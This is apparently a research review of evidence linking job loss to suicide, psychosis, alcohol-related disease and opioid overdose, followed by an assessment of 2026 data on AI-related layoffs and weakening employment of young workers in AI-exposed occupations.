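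Browning and Heinesen built on work by Eliason and Storrie, who studied everyone who lost a job when a Swedish workplace closed in 1987 or 1988. Suicides roughly doubled in the short run among both men and women. Overall mortality rose by 44% among men in the first four years but did not rise among women, and neither group had higher mortality after that. The doubling in suicides is close to the Danish four-year figure. Few other closure studies provide evidence on suicide among women.

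Studies disagree on whether deaths rise after job loss. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, mention a Finnish study that found no increase. They used Pennsylvania records to study men who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as laid off if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm had shrunk by at least 30% from its peak. In the year after losing their jobs, these men died at a rate 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, their annual death rate was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die a year to a year and a half earlier.

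Selection is a greater concern in a mass layoff than in a closure because the firm chooses whom to lay off. Sullivan and von Wachter therefore repeated the analysis for all workers at shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs. The firm's choice cannot affect that comparison, and the results were consistent with the main ones.

However, the Pennsylvania figures cover deaths from all causes, and suicide is probably a small part of them. In Denmark, suicides made up about a fifth of the extra deaths in the year of closure and about a seventh over four years. Heart disease, stroke and other circulatory diseases accounted for more than half. The lasting rise in mortality in Pennsylvania is therefore not evidence that the risk of suicide stays high for twenty years, and in Denmark that risk apparently did not stay high for so long.

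Two findings suggest that job loss is more dangerous when comparable work is hard to find. The Pennsylvania men's long-term earnings fell by 15% to 20%. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that this could account for half to three-quarters of the long-term rise in mortality, although they do not claim that lower earnings caused it. Depression after the layoff, for instance, might have reduced both a man's earnings and his life expectancy. In Denmark, the effects on mortality were larger where local unemployment was high. AI could make comparable work hard to find if it takes over the same task at every employer in a field, because a worker's experience would then be worth less everywhere.

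The effect of age is less clear. Sullivan and von Wachter found little effect on men who lost their jobs near retirement. But *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, a Dutch study of sudden firm closures, found that older men's chance of dying within five years rose by 0.6 percentage points. The study gives stress and changes in lifestyle as likely reasons.

These designs leave out many of the people AI might affect. The Danish and Pennsylvanian studies covered only men with stable jobs. A layoff may shock them more than it would a temporary worker who expects to move on. A graduate who never found a first job would not be in the data. An occupation can also shrink slowly, without any single event to study. *Mortality morbidity and occupational decline* argues that a long decline in people's status and opportunities may damage their health even if nobody loses a job suddenly.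 If so, studies of closures would miss that part of the harm.

### Unemployment rates and suicide rates

Other researchers study whether suicide rates rise with unemployment across whole populations. Carlos Nordt and colleagues' *Modelling suicide and unemployment* (2015), probably the best-known example, covers 63 countries from 2000 to 2011. According to Mathieu and colleagues' summary, the model linked 41,148 suicides to unemployment in 2007 and 46,131 in 2009, after the financial crisis. The increase of 4,983 is about a ninth of the 2009 total, so these estimates imply that most suicides linked to unemployment happen even without a recession.

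Reviewers and journalists have reported another of the results differently. Healio's *Unemployment linked to roughly 45,000 suicides per year* (2015) says that unemployment was associated with a 20% to 30% higher relative risk of suicide in all four world regions. Mathieu and colleagues instead say that 20% to 30% of suicides were related to unemployment. The National Elf Service's headline, *Around one in five suicides across the world linked to unemployment*, gives a third figure.

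The formula for the attributable fraction would attribute between 1% and 2% of suicides to unemployment if the relative risk of 1.2 to 1.3 applied only to unemployed people and they made up 6% of the population. But the model compares countries and years, not individuals. If the relative risk describes how much higher a whole country's suicide rate is because of its unemployment, everyone in the country counts as exposed, and the share of suicides is between 17% and 23%, which fits the headline of one in five. The range of 20% to 30% is therefore the increase in risk, not the share of suicides.

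In the model that fitted best, suicide rates rose about six months before unemployment did, which complicates a causal reading because job losses can't cause suicides that precede them. Nordt suggested that an unexpected rise in unemployment may cause fear and insecurity, and found that the association was stronger in countries where being out of work is uncommon. People may see layoffs coming, and the relative risk of 1.64 for job insecurity fits that idea. But firms often cut hours and pay before they cut jobs, and house prices or savings may already be falling, so the six-month lead could reflect these earlier losses as well as fear of losing work.

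The association also appeared among people over 65, most of whom no longer work. The University of Zurich, where Nordt worked, took this as a sign that unemployment also harms people who have not lost their jobs. The association could equally come from other problems that accompany high unemployment in a bad economy. The researchers lacked the data to include mental disorders in their model.

Population studies face a more general problem, because regional rates of unemployment and suicide don't show whether the people who died were unemployed. Imagine two regions with a million people each. In one, 5% of people are unemployed and 100 die by suicide in a year. In the other, 10% are unemployed and 120 die. The 20 additional people who died might all have been farmers ruined by a drought, which also closed the local canneries and put other people out of work. Even if the regional figures were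 accurate, concluding from them that unemployed people were more likely to die by suicide would be an example of the *ecological fallacy*, which is inferring individuals' risks from data about groups.

Population studies attribute a larger share of suicides to unemployment than studies of individuals do, and the gap is hard to interpret. If 6% of a population is unemployed, Amiri's odds ratio of 1.87 implies that unemployment accounts for about 5% of suicides, and Milner and colleagues' 1.15 implies about 1%. *Unemployment and underemployment are causes of suicide* (Skinner, Osgood and colleagues, 2023) attributes 9.5% of Australian suicides between 2004 and 2016 to people having no work or too little of it, based on monthly data and a test that looks for traces of one variable's history in the record of another. Part of the difference arises because this study included underemployment. The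 rest could be harm to people who still have jobs, such as fear, lower pay or a partner's layoff, which studies of individuals would miss, or it could be the effect of something else that moves with unemployment, and neither kind of study alone can show which.

Despite these problems, many studies find the association. Mathieu and colleagues describe a review of 38 population studies, of which 31 found more suicides when the economy was worse and two found fewer. Another study they describe compared suicides in 54 countries in 2009, the year after the financial crisis began, with the number expected from earlier trends. There were 5,124 more suicides among men than expected. Men's suicides were 4.2% above the trend in Europe and 6.4% above it in the Americas, while women's did not change in Europe. The calculation assumes that the crisis caused every death above the trend, but the increases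 were larger where unemployment had risen more. In a study of 30 countries over five decades, the link between unemployment and suicide was strongest where unemployed people had the least protection.

Milner and colleagues' review of long-term unemployment describes a study by Classen and Dunn of mass layoffs across the 50 US states. Male suicides rose with the number of workers who had been unemployed for 15 to 26 weeks, but not with the number unemployed for longer. Female suicides rose with the number unemployed for more than five weeks. Mass layoffs are a more specific measure of job loss than the unemployment rate, but the study still compares states, so it can't show that the people who died had lost their jobs.

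Few studies avoid both problems. Frasquilho, Matos and colleagues (2016) reviewed 101 studies of recessions and mental health, including suicide, in *Mental health outcomes in times of economic recession*. Only 30 followed the same people over time. Most of the others were surveys at particular moments or comparisons of whole populations. Frasquilho and colleagues conclude only that recessions are "possibly associated" with more mental health problems.

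### When unemployment rises and deaths do not

*Suicide trends in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Pirkis, John and colleagues, 2021) compared suicides in 21 countries with earlier trends and found no significant rise in any of them, although many people had lost their jobs within weeks. This does not fit easily with the expectation that suicides follow unemployment. Depression did become more common in 2020, so the lack of a rise was not because people were coping well in every respect.

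Several things may have made that period unusual. Governments in many rich countries replaced some of the lost income, and many workers expected their old jobs back. Losing work when everyone's life is disrupted may also be less humiliating than being the only person sent home. The fact that the period lasted only a few months explains little by itself, since the Danish suicide risk was highest in the year of closure. The pandemic suggests that nobody can predict suicides by multiplying the number of lost jobs by a fixed risk, but it doesn't refute the evidence from closures.

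The economist Christopher Ruhm (2000) found in *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* that total mortality in US states tended to fall when unemployment rose, although suicides tended to increase. *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2024) compared parts of the United States that the recession of 2007 to 2009 hit more and less severely. Mortality fell more where unemployment rose more, and the difference lasted at least ten years. Cleaner air seems to have been an important reason, and most of the deaths avoided were among older people.

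These findings can be consistent with a higher risk of suicide after job loss, partly because suicides make up only about 1,100 of every 100,000 deaths worldwide. If suicides rose by 5% in a recession while other deaths fell by 0.5%, there would be 55 more suicides and about 495 fewer deaths from other causes, so total mortality would fall.

The people who benefit are also mostly not the people who lose their jobs. Sullivan and von Wachter make this point about their own results, which they think are compatible with Ruhm's. Long-serving workers who lose their jobs are a small fraction of the people a recession affects. The average worker in a recession loses little lifetime income and may have somewhat more free time, but a man who loses a job he has held for years suffers a large, lasting drop in income and usually ends up working just as much as before. Ruhm also measured deaths in the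 same period as the downturn, whereas many of the extra deaths in Pennsylvania came years later. Concluding from falling total mortality that job loss is good for the people who lose their jobs would be another case of the ecological fallacy.

In past recessions, a fall in other deaths has offset whatever risk job loss carries, but this may not happen if AI causes the job loss. In a recession, factories burn less fuel, and fewer people drive to work or have accidents there, because the economy is producing less. If AI replaces workers while output keeps growing, pollution and traffic might not fall much. No study has tested this, and the outcome would depend on how much unemployment AI causes and how quickly people find other work.

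## Job loss, psychosis and substance use

The risk of suicide is highest soon after a job loss. In psychosis, the illness often comes before the job loss, and people stop working years before a doctor diagnoses them. The effect of job loss on alcohol and drug use depends heavily on which substances are available nearby. Estimates for suicide therefore can't be applied to psychosis or substance use.

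### Psychosis among unemployed people

Unemployment is far more strongly associated with psychosis than with suicide. In *Unemployment, ethnicity and psychosis*, Boydell, Bebbington and colleagues (2013) counted first diagnoses of psychosis in part of south London between 1998 and 2004, and found 100 among employed people and 78 among the much smaller number of unemployed people. White unemployed people developed psychosis at 11.7 times the rate of White employed people, with a confidence interval of 6.4 to 19.7.

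The ratio was 60.1 for Black Caribbean unemployed people and 40.7 for Black African unemployed people. Both ratios are relative to employed White people, so they combine the effect of unemployment with that of whatever else raised rates of psychosis among Black Londoners. Boydell and colleagues found no evidence that unemployment multiplied the risk more in one ethnic group than in another. If it multiplied the risk by about 12 in every group, employed Black Caribbean people would have had about five times the rate of employed White people.

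*Further evidence of a cumulative effect of social disadvantage on risk* (Stilo, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues, 2016) compared 332 south Londoners in a first psychotic episode with 301 other local people. When the patients first reached psychiatric services, their odds of being unemployed were 12 times those of the comparison group. The researchers also asked about earlier years, and about five other kinds of disadvantage, such as living alone or having an income below the poverty line. The table shows how much higher the patients' odds were of having at least two of the six disadvantages, after adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity.

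| Time | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Five years before onset | 2.14 (1.35–3.39) |
| One year before onset | 3.35 (2.13–5.27) |
| Onset of psychosis | 7.09 (4.04–12.43) |
| First contact with services | 8.05 (4.61–14.06) |

Unemployment on its own followed a similar pattern, with a smaller excess in the earlier years.

Stilo and colleagues think that disadvantage contributes to psychosis, partly because it was already more common among the patients five years before they became ill. They also point out that 79% of patients reached services within a year of onset, so a long untreated illness cannot explain most of the earlier disadvantage. But onset here means the start of clear psychotic symptoms. Many people first go through a *prodrome*, a period of milder changes such as withdrawal, poor concentration and unusual ideas, which can last for years. Someone in that state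 might lose a job, or never find one, well before clear symptoms appear. The researchers accept that this may explain some of the steep rise in disadvantage close to onset.

### When employment starts to fall

National registers record people's work before diagnosis more fully, without relying on their memories. *Employment Status and Personal Income Before and After Onset* covers all 50,551 people first admitted to hospital in Finland between 1988 and 2015 with schizophrenia, another non-affective psychosis (one that is not part of a mood disorder) or bipolar disorder. It compares each person with five others of the same sex and age.

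At the end of the year of first admission, 14% of people with schizophrenia had a job, compared with 33% of those with other non-affective psychoses and 43% of those with bipolar disorder. In the comparison groups, 65% to 69% had a job. Employment had been falling for years before admission, and average earnings dropped fastest between three years and one year before it. The typical person with schizophrenia had no earnings even several years before admission.

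Danish records show an even longer decline. Greve and Nielsen (2013), in *Useful beautiful minds*, found that employment among people with schizophrenia dropped considerably six years before their first psychiatric treatment. After treatment began, it levelled off at 18%. An older Danish study, which Stilo and colleagues describe, found that people admitted to hospital with schizophrenia were less likely than others to have been in full employment up to 15 years earlier.

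These patterns fit social selection well. If early symptoms make it hard to hold a job, employment should fall before diagnosis, and it should fall furthest in the most disabling illness, as it did in Finland. However, timing alone doesn't rule out social causation, because years without work could slowly increase a vulnerable person's risk, and the registers don't record why people stopped working.

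The Swedish study *Social Adversity in Childhood and the Risk of Developing Psychosis* avoids part of this problem by looking at unemployment during childhood. It followed 2.1 million people born between 1963 and 1983 and found more psychosis among those who had grown up in households with unemployment. A child's future illness is unlikely to have caused a parent's unemployment. But a parent's mental illness might have caused it, and the child might have inherited the same vulnerability. Growing up with unemployment could also have a different effect from losing a job as an adult.

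### Psychosis across places and recessions

If unemployment really multiplied the risk of psychosis by 12, it would account for about 40% of first episodes in a population with 6% unemployment, and places with high unemployment would have many more cases.

Brink, Andleeb and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Social Deprivation and Cannabis Use in Explaining Variation*, compared 2,460 first episodes of psychosis in 14 places in Europe and Brazil. Unemployment ranged from 3% in Cambridgeshire to nearly 18% in Valencia. After adjustment for population make-up and other features of each place, places with unemployment 5.5 percentage points higher had 0.94 times the incidence (confidence interval 0.77 to 1.14). If unemployment raised the risk of psychosis twelvefold, incidence in those places would have been roughly 30% higher, which is well outside that interval. A doubling of risk would have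 made it only about 5% higher, too small a difference for the study to detect.

So the comparison is evidence against a very large effect but not a modest one. Even that conclusion is tentative because the ecological fallacy can also hide a real effect. High unemployment and high home ownership often occurred together, especially in Spain, and 14 places are too few to separate their effects reliably. The analysis also linked higher unemployment to about half the incidence of affective psychoses, those that occur with depression or mania. The researchers had not expected this. It is more likely that places with high unemployment differed in some other way than that unemployment protects people. Brink and colleagues cite earlier studies that did link area unemployment to schizophrenia.

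Evidence from a recession suggests the opposite. *Trends in Socioeconomic Inequalities in incidence of Severe Mental Illness* (Lee, DelPozo-Banos and colleagues, 2023) used health records for 4.4 million people in Wales from 2000 to 2017. New diagnoses of schizophrenia-related disorders fell between 2004 and 2009 and then rose until 2014. The trend for bipolar disorder turned upwards in 2008. Both changes appeared in GP records as well as hospital records, so a change in how one service recorded illness probably doesn't explain them.

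Still, the study had no data on who was unemployed. The recession also brought debt and falling wages, and the government then cut public services and reassessed the benefits of about 1.5 million people. Some claimants may have sought a diagnosis because they needed medical evidence for their claims. If job losses were the main cause, one might also expect the gap between poorer and richer areas to have widened, but it mostly did not. The exception was bipolar disorder in hospital records, where the gap grew by 1.6% a year after 2010. Lee and colleagues cite a separate study of GP records across the United Kingdom, which also found that the gap in severe mental illness did not widen after the recession.

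### How much of the link could be causal

The south London ratios of about 12 do not show how much job loss increases the risk of psychosis, because they are based on people's employment at or near diagnosis, when many may already have lost their jobs because of illness. Job loss plausibly has some causal effect, since it brings stress, isolation and poverty, which may all make psychosis more likely. However, *Stress, Environment and Early Psychosis*, a 2023 review, describes the evidence linking socioeconomic disadvantage to the onset of psychosis as inconclusive.

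A better test would be to count first psychotic episodes after plant closures, as Browning and Heinesen did with suicides in Denmark. None of the psychosis studies described here used this design. At the average incidence in Brink and colleagues' data, about 21 per 100,000 people a year, a group as large as Browning and Heinesen's 33,070 laid-off men would have roughly 27 first episodes in four years, enough to detect a doubling.

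Such a study would still leave out people without steady jobs. That is a serious gap for psychosis, because 62% of the first episodes in Brink and colleagues' study were in people under 35.

Unemployment could also affect the course of an existing illness. The Finnish study cites some evidence that people with severe mental disorders are less likely to enter hospital once they have a job. Selection is a problem here too, since people who are recovering are better able to work. But if work does help recovery, AI could harm people with psychosis by reducing the number of jobs open to them, even if it caused no new cases.

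### Alcohol

People who lose their jobs may drink more to cope with the stress, or less because they have less money. Both could happen in the same recession, so average drinking across the whole population could stay the same while some people came to serious harm.

*Economic Recession and the Long Term Risk of Psychiatric Disorders* (Jarroch, Tajik and colleagues, 2022) studied the aftermath of Finland's recession in the early 1990s, when unemployment rose from about 5% to almost 20%. Between 1998 and 2001, the researchers asked people aged 53 to 73 whether the recession had harmed them or their families, for example through unemployment, lower income or bankruptcy. About two-thirds said it had. The researchers then used hospital records to see who developed an alcohol-related disease by the end of 2018.

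Men who reported hardship had 4.44 times the risk of other men, but the confidence interval ran from 1.04 to 18.90. Only 26 men became cases, 24 in the hardship group and two in the other, so one or two more cases among the men without hardship would have changed the result a great deal. Among women, hardship was not linked to more disease. But a formal test did not show that men and women differed, so the study is only weak evidence that hardship doesn't raise women's risk.

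The figure also isn't an estimate of the effect of job loss, because hardship could mean a pay cut or trouble elsewhere in the family. The people who reported hardship were also more likely to have been unemployed before the recession, so some of their problems may have started before it. However, the study may have missed some harm, because it excluded people who were already drinking excessively when they joined, several years after the recession, and some of them may have started because of the recession.

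The study counted physical conditions such as liver disease, pancreatitis and nerve damage, rather than alcohol use disorder. A person can be dependent on alcohol without having any of these conditions. Most of them develop after years of heavy drinking, which may be why the harm seems to emerge so late.

Studies of plant closures suggest that some deaths come sooner. *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott, 2017) reports that Browning and Heinesen found more deaths from alcohol-related disease among Danish workers after their plants closed, mainly in the short run. People who already had liver damage might die within a few years if they began drinking more, whereas new drinkers would usually take longer to become ill. Frasquilho and colleagues concluded that recessions are associated with more substance-related problems, but their category combines smoking, drinking and drug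 use, so the finding is weak evidence about alcohol in particular.

### Opioids and local unemployment

Opioids include heroin, fentanyl and many prescription painkillers. Most research linking them to job loss comes from the United States, where overdose deaths rose sharply after the late 1990s.

Hollingsworth, Ruhm and Simon (2017), in *Macroeconomic conditions and opioid abuse*, compared changes in unemployment and opioid harm across US counties. When a county's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, its opioid death rate rose by 3.6%, or 0.19 deaths per 100,000 people. Emergency department visits for opioid overdoses rose by 7%. The death data cover the whole country from 1999 to 2014, according to a conference abstract of the study, but the emergency visit data come from only some states.

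By these figures, a severe recession that added five points to unemployment would cause about one more opioid death per 100,000 people each year, if the link is causal. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, which covers research on the US overdose epidemic, mentions a similar result from 2006 data, in which overdose deaths were 4.6% higher for a 1% increase in county unemployment. These effects are fairly small, but studies of more lasting economic damage have found much larger ones.

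### Car plants and trade

Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, studied 112 US counties with a lot of manufacturing, all within commuting distance of a car assembly plant. A nearby plant closed between 2002 and 2009 in 29 of the counties, while the plants near the other 83 stayed open throughout the study period, 1999 to 2016. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in opioid overdose mortality in one group with the change in the other over the same period. This removes fixed differences between counties and national trends that affect all counties equally.

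Before the closures, opioid deaths followed similar trends in both groups of counties. Afterwards they rose faster for about five years in counties where a plant had closed, and then the gap levelled off. By the fifth year, there were 8.6 more deaths per 100,000 working-age adults than the comparison counties' trend would predict, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 14.6. This is a large increase, which the article reports as 85% over a rate of 12 per 100,000 in the comparison counties, although 8.6 is about 72% of 12.

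White men aged 18 to 34 had the largest increase, at 20.1 deaths per 100,000, compared with 12.8 among white men aged 35 to 65. Many of the younger men would have had little time to build a career at the plant, and some may never have worked there. They could have been counting on jobs that no longer existed. But death certificates did not list occupations, so nobody knows how many of the dead had lost a job at the plant, had a relative who did, or lived in a town that declined after it closed.

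Several checks support a causal reading. The effect was much smaller, and not statistically significant, in counties with less manufacturing, and there was no sign that people moving away explained the result. The main weakness is that the closures happened in only ten local labour markets. If heroin or fentanyl happened to spread faster in those places in the same years, the estimated effect of the closures would include deaths they did not cause.

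Pierce and Schott studied a change that affected many more places. In October 2000, the United States permanently gave China the low tariffs that Congress had previously reviewed every year. This removed the threat of a sudden increase without changing the tariffs, so companies had more reason to make goods in China for American buyers. Counties were more exposed if their industries had faced a larger possible increase. The size of that increase depended mostly on tariffs that Congress set in 1930, so the counties' health in 2000 is unlikely to have influenced it.

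Pierce and Schott compared a county at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. After the change, fatal drug overdoses in the more exposed county rose, relative to the less exposed one, by 25% of the average rate in 2000. For suicide, the increase was 4.4%. These effects appeared only among white people, and deaths from alcohol-related liver disease rose significantly only among white men. The figures come from a 2017 draft. The abstract of the published article (2020) mentions only the overdoses, for which the evidence was always stronger.

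The draft also estimates that a 1.7-percentage-point rise in unemployment due to trade exposure was associated with 56% more overdose deaths. Hollingsworth and colleagues' estimate would imply only about 6% more opioid deaths for the same rise. Part of the gap may come from how long unemployment stayed high. Unemployment usually falls again after a recession, but the counties most exposed to Chinese imports still had higher unemployment years later.

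The larger figure probably also overstates the effect of unemployment. The method assumes that trade affected overdoses only by raising unemployment, but trade competition also pushed people out of the labour force, lowered earnings and reduced local public services. Any deaths caused by those changes would be counted as effects of unemployment.

If AI permanently removes a kind of work from an area, the car-plant and trade studies may be a better guide than studies of ordinary recessions. They are less useful if AI job losses are spread thinly across many places, because much of the harm in these studies may come from the decline of a whole community. Someone who loses an office job in a prosperous city would not experience that decline.

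### Drug supply and differences between countries

The supply of opioids explains most of the national rise in opioid deaths. In the car-plant study, the counties that kept their plants averaged about one opioid death per 100,000 working-age adults in 2001. Five years after plants closed elsewhere, their rate was about 12. Lost car plants cannot explain that increase. Venkataramani and colleagues cite research linking opioid dependence and overdose to doctors' prescribing and to the growing availability of synthetic opioids.

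*The Opioid Epidemic Was Not Caused by Economic Distress* takes this side of the argument. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Supply can explain why deaths rose across the country, while job loss helps to explain why they rose more in some places than in others. Pierce and Schott still found the link with trade after accounting for state laws on prescription opioids, so differences in those laws do not seem to explain it.

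The drug supply also changes how deadly a given amount of drug use is. Suppose 1,000 people return to using opioids after losing their jobs. If 1% die of an overdose in the following year, there are 10 deaths. If the supply is more potent and 4% die, there are 40, even though job loss has affected the drug use of the same number of people. Studies that count deaths can therefore find very different effects of job loss in two countries where people respond to unemployment in much the same way.

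This could be why the Finnish evidence concerns alcohol and the American evidence concerns opioids. Other differences may matter too, since Americans who lose their jobs may also lose their health insurance, and countries vary in how much lost income they replace. No study described here tests these explanations against each other. Using the American overdose figures to predict the effect of AI layoffs in another country requires assuming that its drug supply and safety net are similar.

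Opioid supply may also explain some of the differences between ethnic groups. Venkataramani and colleagues note that exposure to the opioid crisis varied by age, sex and race. Job loss may have led to fewer opioid deaths among people with less access to the drugs, even if it was just as distressing for them. The estimates for non-white people were also imprecise because the populations were small.

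There is much less evidence for other drugs. Hollingsworth and colleagues found that deaths from all drugs rose with unemployment, but opioids drove the increase. In the car-plant study, overdose deaths from all drugs rose by 9.5 per 100,000, only slightly more than the 8.6 for opioids. Job loss might still increase the use of cocaine, amphetamines or cannabis, but counting deaths would miss nearly all of that harm because most people who use these drugs do not die of an overdose.

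The table below compares the outcomes and shows how strong the evidence is that job loss causes each one. That evidence can be weak even where the association is strong.

| Outcome | Evidence that job loss is a cause | Likely direction | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Moderate to strong, mainly from plant closures | Job loss increases risk, but earlier illness explains part of the link with ordinary unemployment | Highest in the first year, then fades |
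| Psychosis | Weak | Mostly from early illness to lost work, with some effect of job loss possible | Employment falls years before treatment; any lag after job loss is unknown |
| Alcohol-related disease | Weak to moderate, mostly in men | Probably both | Some deaths within a few years; new disease may take a decade or more |
| Opioid overdose | Moderate in the United States, little elsewhere | Local job loss increases deaths where dangerous opioids are available | Builds over about five years, then levels off |
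| Harm from other drugs | Very weak | Unclear | Unknown |

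## From AI adoption to lost jobs

However dangerous it is to lose a job, the labour-market pathway does little harm if few people lose jobs to AI. The pathway has two steps, from AI to job loss and from job loss to illness. The research on suicide, psychosis and substance use covers only the second. Writers on AI's hazards to workers discuss job loss more than any other hazard. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, found it in 120 of 216 sources, though only 40 of the 120 were primary research. They point out that such counts reflect how much people have written about a hazard, not how large it is.

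### How AI changes the demand for workers

AI rarely takes over a whole job at once, because most jobs combine tasks it does well with tasks it does badly. For example, an insurer might have 12 claims handlers who each settle 100 claims a month. If new software reads the forms and each handler can then settle 150, the insurer needs only eight people for the same 1,200 claims. But if faster service attracts enough customers to bring in 1,800 claims, it needs all 12, and beyond that it has to recruit. So the effect on jobs depends on both what the software can do and how much more customers want to buy.

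If the insurer does need fewer people, it can lay off four handlers or wait for four to leave and not replace them. Waiting avoids severance pay and bad publicity. It also moves the loss from the current staff to people who would have applied for those jobs.

AI can also change pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) describes Autor and Thompson's argument that whether pay rises or falls depends on which tasks disappear. If AI does the easy parts of a job, fewer people are qualified for what remains, and their pay may rise. If it does the expert parts, more people can do the job, and pay may fall.

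AI can also create work. Casey Mulligan, a former White House economist, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices helped increase demand for economists (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

### What a layoff announcement can show

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the firm's figures, employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026. From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

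These figures record the reasons employers gave for cutting jobs, which may not be the real ones. A company may cite AI because it sounds more like progress than falling sales, or because the company doesn't want to admit that it hired too many people during the pandemic. Managers may also cut staff because they expect AI to do the work, and then find that it can't. Or they may cut staff to pay for AI. In that case AI caused the job losses, so the harm belongs to the labour-market pathway, but the losses aren't displacement because AI hasn't taken over the work.

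The count can also be too low. Some employers will avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity, and employers don't announce the jobs they decide not to advertise.

An employer's claim that AI caused job cuts would be more convincing if the employer named the tasks that AI now does, and if similar employers without AI had kept their staff. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas and Lightcast, a labour-market data company, want the work that AI changes to be named in any plan that cites AI.

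Announcements can also describe cuts that are years away. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) notes that in November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some of those jobs may be eliminated as people retire, without anyone being laid off. Employers blamed AI for more than 16 times as many cuts in November as in October. The jump probably reflects a few large announcements rather than a sudden improvement in AI's ability to replace people. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI as part of long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

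Employers announced 692,510 job cuts for all reasons in the first 11 months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. This is weak evidence against AI layoffs, because more than half of the drop came from government, where cuts fell by 92%. But even if employers were right about every cut they blamed on AI, the 142,393 such cuts in 11 months are few compared with the well over a million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

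### Employment in late 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Mass displacement would normally push it much higher. Yet payrolls fell by 6,000 from October, although forecasters had expected them to grow by about 90,000.

Unemployment can stay low while hiring is weak because the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 that month. The economist Dean Baker pointed out that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which was probably enough to stop unemployment rising when there was almost no net immigration. A low rate therefore doesn't show that a new graduate can easily find a job.

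The clearest sign of job losses is among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three rose by about 10%. The two most exposed groups therefore employed 19% fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with the rest. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

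The number of young workers has fallen in some occupations, including software development and customer service, according to a dashboard the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates monthly. The number of young home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, has grown.

The 19% gap comes from hiring, not from a fifth of these young workers losing their jobs. After 2022, young people left their jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much where exposure to AI was highest as where it was lowest. A missing job also doesn't always leave someone unemployed. If a graduate who would have become a programmer works as a home health aide instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group, so one person widens the gap twice. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only about 2%, but employment grew in every older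 age group, by as much as 11%.

The gap is also small compared with the whole labour market. People aged 22 to 25 held about 7% of the jobs in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample, and 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. If AI caused the entire difference between an 11% fall and a 10% rise, it would have removed about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms, and when they allow for remote work and for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. They also compared occupations by how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks, but not consistently where they mostly work alongside the chatbot. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

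Education is the biggest difficulty. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, may have reduced demand for young graduates. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so demand may have fallen because AI can do more of graduates' work. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, much as adjusting for depression can hide part of the effect of job loss on suicide.

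Some of the decline also predates widespread use of AI. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, then shrank to roughly their earlier position by November 2022. A correction alone should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably drove the earlier part.

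### Why the analyses disagree

Two other analyses find weakness in the job market for the kinds of work that AI can do. Kaymak (2026) studied unemployment for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, and *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report on white-collar work by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant effect on graduate unemployment, and the Budget Lab at Yale's October analysis, covered by EconoTimes, found no significant effect across the workforce.

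| Source | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records to June 2026 | People aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | Employment 19% below where it would be had it kept pace |
| Kaymak | Movements in and out of unemployment since late 2022 | More and less exposed occupations | Unemployment rose more in exposed occupations because people took longer to find work |
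| Irwin and Brown | White-collar employment | Growth trend from 2005 to 2019 | 1.5 million fewer jobs than the trend |
| Fairlie and Wu | Household survey, including June to August 2026 | Recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees | No significant relative rise in unemployment |
| EconoTimes, on Yale's Budget Lab | Measures of AI use, employment and unemployment | Whether jobs or unemployment track AI use | No link |

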